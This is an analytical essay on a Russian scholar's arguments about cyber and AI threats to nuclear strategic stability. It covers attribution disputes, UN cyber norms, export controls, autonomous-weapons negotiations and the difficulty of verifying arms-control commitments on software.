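In 2018 the US Defense Department adopted a strategy of "persistent engagement" and "defend forward", which means confronting opponents continuously and disrupting their operations close to the source, before they reach American networks. Karasev, in his chapter in IMEMO's *Russia* (2022), a supplement to the Russian edition of the SIPRI yearbook, interprets this as opening the way to continuous covert operations inside potential adversaries' networks. He finds it especially dangerous that the strategy allows such operations in peacetime. The Trump administration also removed some of the approvals that had slowed offensive operations. Before his election, Biden said he would review the policy, partly because of the risk of escalation. No change had been announced by 2022, which Karasev took as consent to continue the policy.

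Karasev's main example of the strategy in practice is a *New York Times* report of June 2019 that the United States had penetrated Russia's power grid. In the RIAC article he wonders whether the report is true, and in 2022 he calls it unconfirmed evidence. American officials reportedly used such intrusions as "signals" to deter opponents. Karasev is less cautious in maintaining that signals sent through attacks on civilian facilities "can only lead to escalation", since no known military escalation followed the reported intrusion.

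In another case from the same article, however, a cyberattack seems to have taken the place of an airstrike, which would probably have killed people. After Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, Trump decided against a military response, and according to media reports US Cyber Command attacked Iranian units' computers. The United States blamed those units for attacks on oil tankers, but Karasev objects that it gave no evidence. Iran is not a nuclear power, so the case shows little about how Russia or China would react to an intrusion into their nuclear command, where even a limited operation could look like preparation for a first strike.

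### Public attribution and Russian operations

Karasev objects that public attribution, in which a government publicly blames a particular state for a cyberattack, replaces investigation and proof with the political "appointment" of a culprit. He connects this with nuclear war by noting that the 2018 American cyber strategy allows a military response to cyberattacks and names Russia and China among the main opponents. An accusation might therefore contribute to a confrontation between nuclear powers, but Karasev gives no case in which one changed anyone's calculation about a first strike.

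He is also too quick to dismiss the evidence. In 2019 he called Russian interference in the US presidential election "unproved". Seven months earlier the US Justice Department had published an indictment that named twelve officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, and their units, and described how they had stolen and released documents. The Russian government denies the interference, and an indictment is not a conviction, but this one was much more than a bare accusation.

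The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, is a harder case for both sides. It began on February 24, 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine. The Ghana Report's *UK blames Russia for satellite internet hack at start of war* reports that it caused outages for several thousand Ukrainian customers and affected wind farms and internet users in Central Europe. The attack damaged tens of thousands of terminals beyond repair but left the satellite unharmed. Officials had long suspected Russia but lacked the evidence to say so in public. Everstine's *U.S., Europe Officials Blame Russia For Viasat Attack* reports that the United States, the European Union and others formally blamed Russia only on May 10. According to a State Department statement quoted by The CyberWire, the aim was to disrupt Ukrainian command and control.

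Those 75 days support Karasev's view that attribution is slow, but they count against the idea that Western governments name whichever culprit suits them. His case is stronger on the quality of the public evidence. EuRepoC (2023), a European database of cyber incidents, notes that the security company SentinelOne found similarities between the Viasat malware and earlier code widely linked to the GRU, but declined to name the GRU's hackers as the source. The governments relied on American and British intelligence that outsiders couldn't fully check. Still, the timing and the military value of the target make Russia by far the most likely attacker. Moscow routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks.

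Karasev revised his 2022 article on May 31, three weeks after the attribution, and it doesn't mention Viasat. In it, he claims that Russian doctrine does not make offensive operations in the information space a goal. The documents he cites partly support this. A 2011 defense ministry paper puts negotiation and the UN Security Council first and permits self-defense if a conflict escalates. He acknowledges that Russia has created information operations troops, but explains them as a response to what other states were building and mentions counterpropaganda as one of their tasks.

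A state's published doctrine is weak evidence of what its intelligence services do, particularly if the state denies their operations. Karasev seems to understand this when he writes about the United States. He judges its conduct by press leaks and officials' remarks as well as its strategies, but he judges Russia only by its documents. If he applied the same standard to both, the attack on Viasat and the wider campaigns against Ukraine that Chatham House (2023) examines would make Russia a leading example of the offensive behavior he warns about.

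Those campaigns also suggest he overestimates what such operations can achieve. Wilde (2024), in *Russia’s Countervalue Cyber Approach*, finds that they were less decisive than many had feared and their victims more resilient. The Viasat attack spilled over into NATO countries, and the alliance did not treat it as a reason to enter the war. But the attack disabled a commercial service, and governments had 75 days to decide whom to blame. If a nuclear power lost contact with its early-warning satellites during a crisis, its leaders would have to decide within minutes whether the cause was a fault, a criminal or the start of an attack.

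## What limits Karasev thinks states could agree on

Karasev wants nuclear powers to reduce that uncertainty by agreeing on rules before a crisis begins. He outlines his proposals briefly at the end of the 2020 and 2022 articles, but neither article explains how one state could check that another was complying. This is a serious gap because the rules would mostly govern software. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not programs, which their owners can copy or rewrite in minutes.

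### From shared concepts to bilateral agreements

In 2020 Karasev wanted states to begin by recognizing the new threats and including them in the concept of strategic stability. This step would not require states to give up weapons or admit inspectors, so there would be nothing to verify. It could still be useful if it brought the security of warning and command computers into nuclear talks, which have traditionally dealt with missiles and warheads.

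Karasev then expected countries to agree on rules within like-minded groups, because the UN talks had produced no concrete results and many people saw a chance of progress only in regional formats. Bilateral agreements might become possible only after that. Countries that already use the same terms can agree faster, as the members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization did in 2009. But starting with groups could make a bilateral deal harder to reach, because Russia and the United States would join different groups and each would come to the talks with rules that its partners had already approved. Russia's rules would probably cover foreign influence on public opinion, which Western governments would resist.

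Karasev's priority for cooperation between Russia and the United States is to reduce third-party cyber and cognitive threats to nuclear command and control and to missile defense. This is probably his best idea. Neither country wants a criminal group or a small state to trick the other into launching, so they could work on this without first settling what they do to each other's networks.

But the same knowledge is useful for attack. If American engineers told their Russian counterparts how someone could feed false data into an early-warning radar, they would be giving Russia a way to do it. The two countries could more safely exchange warnings about malicious software already in circulation, or agree on whom to call when a warning system behaves strangely. Each would notice if the other stopped answering, but could not verify whether a supposed third party was secretly working for the other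 side.

### The 2013 precedent

Karasev's model for such cooperation is a joint statement on confidence-building that Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin issued in June 2013. It interests him because they managed it without a multilateral agreement or even a common terminology. He calls this another possible path to transparency and confidence, and leaves its implementation for separate consideration. The example also undercuts his own sequence, in which like-minded groups define the rules first, because the two presidents didn't wait for that.

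The measures were modest and practical. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malware that seemed to come from the other's territory. Officials could ask about a suspicious incident through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries had set up in the 1980s to notify each other of missile launches. A direct telephone line would connect senior security officials in the White House and the Kremlin.

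None of this requires access to anyone's code. A state can't verify an answer it gets over a hotline, but an early denial or an offer to help find the culprit may help when there are only minutes to decide. In October 2016, the Obama administration used the nuclear centers' channel to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. Russia received the message but continued to deny any involvement.

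### UN norms for cyberspace

UN expert groups on information security worked in five rounds between 2004 and 2017. Karasev considers their recognition that international law applies to the ICT environment a significant achievement. He says the same of the 2015 report, in which experts from 20 countries, including Russia, the United States and China, agreed on norms of responsible behavior. One norm is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. Another is that states should protect their own critical infrastructure.

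Karasev thinks these norms could apply to strategic stability, but they would have to be read broadly. The first refers to infrastructure that provides services to the public, which describes a power station better than a missile-warning radar. It also prohibits damage but doesn't clearly prohibit a quiet intrusion that could cause damage later. The norms are also "soft law", as Karasev points out, and create no legal obligation.

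The next group had to work out how to apply them, and in 2017 it failed to agree on a report. Much of the dispute was over whether to affirm explicitly that the right of self-defense and the laws of war cover cyber operations. Western governments wanted this as a limit on how states behave. But Andrei Krutskikh, Russia's special representative on the subject, had said in 2015, in a remark Karasev quotes in his later article, that Russia and its partners wanted to prevent the military and political use of ICTs, not to legalize or regulate conflict in that area. In 2018 the disagreement led to two parallel UN bodies, an expert group in which the United States played the leading role and an open-ended working group under the informal leadership of Russia and China.

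In 2020 Karasev could not tell whether the split would allow any progress, but by 2022 he was more hopeful. Both groups had ended positively, with Russia taking part in the American-led one and the United States in the other. At their June 2021 summit, Putin and Biden had announced a joint consultative group to discuss which critical infrastructure lay beyond their "red lines". Later that year the General Assembly adopted a resolution that the two countries had drafted together, which mentions possible additional binding obligations in the future.

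Karasev argues that binding measures are already clearly needed, because leaders short of time could escalate after any incident they think crosses a red line. He wants states first to develop a common understanding of cyber threats to military and strategic stability, and then to create mechanisms for preventing incidents. This sequence no longer includes the like-minded groups of 2020. He finished revising the article three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when Russian officials were already saying that Washington had closed the consultation channel. He still considers cooperation necessary, because no country can deal with cyber threats alone, but he does not specify what form it could take.

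He also wants governments to return to Putin's 2020 proposal for a global agreement not to strike first with cyber weapons, modeled on a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Neither Russia nor the United States makes that nuclear pledge, and a cyber version would be harder to rely on. A nuclear explosion would be an obvious violation, whereas a government may not discover a cyberattack for months and may never prove who carried it out. States would also have to agree on what counts as a strike. An intruder who breaks into a command network to read messages has already done much of the work needed to disable it. A pledge that allows espionage would therefore also allow preparations for a first strike, and the major powers are unlikely to sign one that forbids espionage.

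A single Global Mechanism has since replaced the two rival UN groups. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as a permanent, open forum for state-led discussions. According to the meeting summaries in UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, the Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York from July 20 to 24, 2026. Delegates adopted the agenda without objection, which was an achievement given the history. They also discussed a directory of contact points that governments can use to reach one another after an incident. The directory extends the practical idea behind the 2013 statement to many more countries.

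The norms on the agenda were still voluntary, so states have not agreed to the binding obligations Karasev wanted. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that states gave most of their attention to threats, and it cites an official view that the greatest danger is the use of ICTs to undermine sovereignty and interfere in countries' internal affairs. States in the new forum evidently still disagree about what information security covers.

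Discussing cyber rules and military AI together, as Karasev does, has also become more common. *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examines what lessons talks on ICT security could offer for talks on military AI, including lessons about accountability and confidence-building.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Karasev argues that the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2017 exemptions for intrusion software help cyber weapons spread. Defenders of the exemptions say the original 2013 rules hindered the people who fix software. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may have to send the company working attack code to prove it, and under those rules sending the code could require an export license. Criminals could go on using the flaw while the researcher waited for the license.

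The wording mostly supports the defenders. The exemptions cover exchanges with people or organizations responsible for fixing a flaw or dealing with an incident, so they don't protect a broker who sells the same flaw to a foreign spy agency. But Karasev's article provides material for a better objection. Since 2008 the United States has had a Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide whether to make a newly discovered flaw public or keep it for surveillance, law enforcement or national security. Britain has a similar procedure. If a government both coordinates repairs and collects flaws for its own use, a report sent to get software fixed could help build a weapon.

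Wassenaar members, including Russia, decide by consensus, so Russia accepted the exemptions that Karasev criticizes. Repealing them would achieve little without a way to enforce the stricter rule. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of missile parts, but attack code can be sent in an encrypted message, and the code is the same whether the recipient intends to repair the flaw it targets or exploit it.

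### Autonomous weapons and the Russian position

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2016 the treaty's members set up an expert group to examine, among other things, how LAWS affect regional and global stability and what cyber risks they face. Karasev singles out three conclusions from the group's 2017 report: the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject, international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons, and states must ensure accountability for any lethal action by the weapons they use.

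In 2018 the group produced ten possible guiding principles, one of which Karasev considers essential for the security of LAWS. Under it, a state developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and "data spoofing", along with the risk that terrorists will obtain the weapons. Spoofing is close to what he calls a cognitive attack. But a state need only consider these safeguards, not adopt them. The principle also covers only weapons, so it doesn't apply to the software in a warning center. Even the binding ban Karasev wanted would not have covered that software, although by his own argument much of the nuclear danger lies there.

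Karasev called it a step backward when states including Russia, the United States, Israel, South Korea and Australia refused to negotiate such a ban. Vladimir Yermakov, the head of the Russian delegation, explained Russia's refusal in 2018 by saying that there were no working examples of LAWS, no agreed specifications or definitions, and large differences among the participants.

The Russian government set out a fuller case in its 2025 *Document Pursuant to UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239*. Russia had voted against that resolution, which invited states to give their views on military AI, but still responded. The government sees no convincing grounds for new restrictions, because existing law already applies, and considers even nonbinding rules of conduct premature. It also argues that AI can aim more accurately than a human operator and so spare civilians, and that highly automated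 weapons already in service don't need special restrictions. It says that humans remain responsible for the use of force, but that each state should choose its own methods of control.

Some of this is reasonable, since a careless definition of LAWS could cover air defenses that have operated for decades. But humanitarian law mainly governs how armed forces fight and whom they must spare, and it does little to keep a false alarm from starting a war. The Russian document doesn't mention nuclear weapons at all. Its measures for reducing risk even include giving priority to AI in collecting and processing information for military decisions. Software of this kind put the school in Minab on a target list. In a nuclear warning center, it would be an obvious target for the attacks Karasev describes.

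Karasev and his government also differ over where to negotiate. In 2020 he saw groups of like-minded states as the way to make progress. Russia opposes discussing military AI in small groups that leave out most UN members, and calls the Western-organized summits on its responsible use destructive. But Russia has been willing to agree on information security with a few close partners, so its objection may depend more on who organizes a group than on the group's size.

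Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, whose work on autonomous weapons Karasev cites, is closer to the official line. At an April 2026 seminar described by PIR Center (2026), he argued that a ban on LAWS was impossible and that the international talks were stagnating, though he hoped the CCW would become the best forum for them. When the talks resumed in Geneva from August 31 to September 4, the United States and Russia had several provisions on human control removed from the text. Kozyulin told the news site Lenta.ru that the two countries were removing value judgments and bringing the document into line with humanitarian law. He asked how anyone could turn human dignity into specific treaty provisions.

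The question about dignity is fair, but human control is easier to specify. The Russian document itself lists ways to exercise that control, such as restricting a weapon's target types, operating time and area, and testing the weapon in realistic conditions. Negotiators could turn these measures into treaty provisions if their governments wanted them to.

In November the CCW's members met again in Geneva to decide what should follow the expert group. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives a treaty supporter's account of the last night. A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about two in the morning on November 21, the proposal was only to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced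 "negotiate", and the proposal no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

After more than a decade of discussion, states agreed to draft an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak outcome to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States. The drafting requires consensus, so either country can still block a binding result.

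### The problem of verification

In October 2026 Kozyulin told Lenta.ru why he doubted that states would create an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). He considers it "practically impossible" to verify a comprehensive ban, because advanced work may be secret, the technology has many users, and civilian products can have military uses. AI spreads quickly, and developers can build it into many systems.

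Some military AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material. IAEA inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, which is hard to enrich and impossible to copy. Inspectors might monitor the huge data centers that train the most capable AI models, but a program that classifies radar signals could run on equipment that nobody would notice.

If a government nevertheless allowed foreign inspectors to examine its warning software, they could record a digital fingerprint of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the fingerprint at the next visit. A match would show that the inspected copy had not changed, but not that the warning center was using that copy. It also would not show that the program was safe, since it might still contain one of Karasev's "cognitive bombs". The inspectors might also discover flaws that their own country could exploit.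 Repairing such flaws would change the program, so each security update would require a new inspection.

Kozyulin's objection is therefore strong against a ban on military AI, but weaker against commitments that states have their own reasons to keep. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither could inspect the other's command system, but neither had much to gain by secretly letting a machine start a nuclear war. States would also gain little by secretly breaking a commitment to protect nuclear command from third parties, as Karasev proposes. A promise not to strike first with cyber weapons would be more tempting to break, because a country that secretly prepared to disable its rival's nuclear command might hope to escape retaliation.
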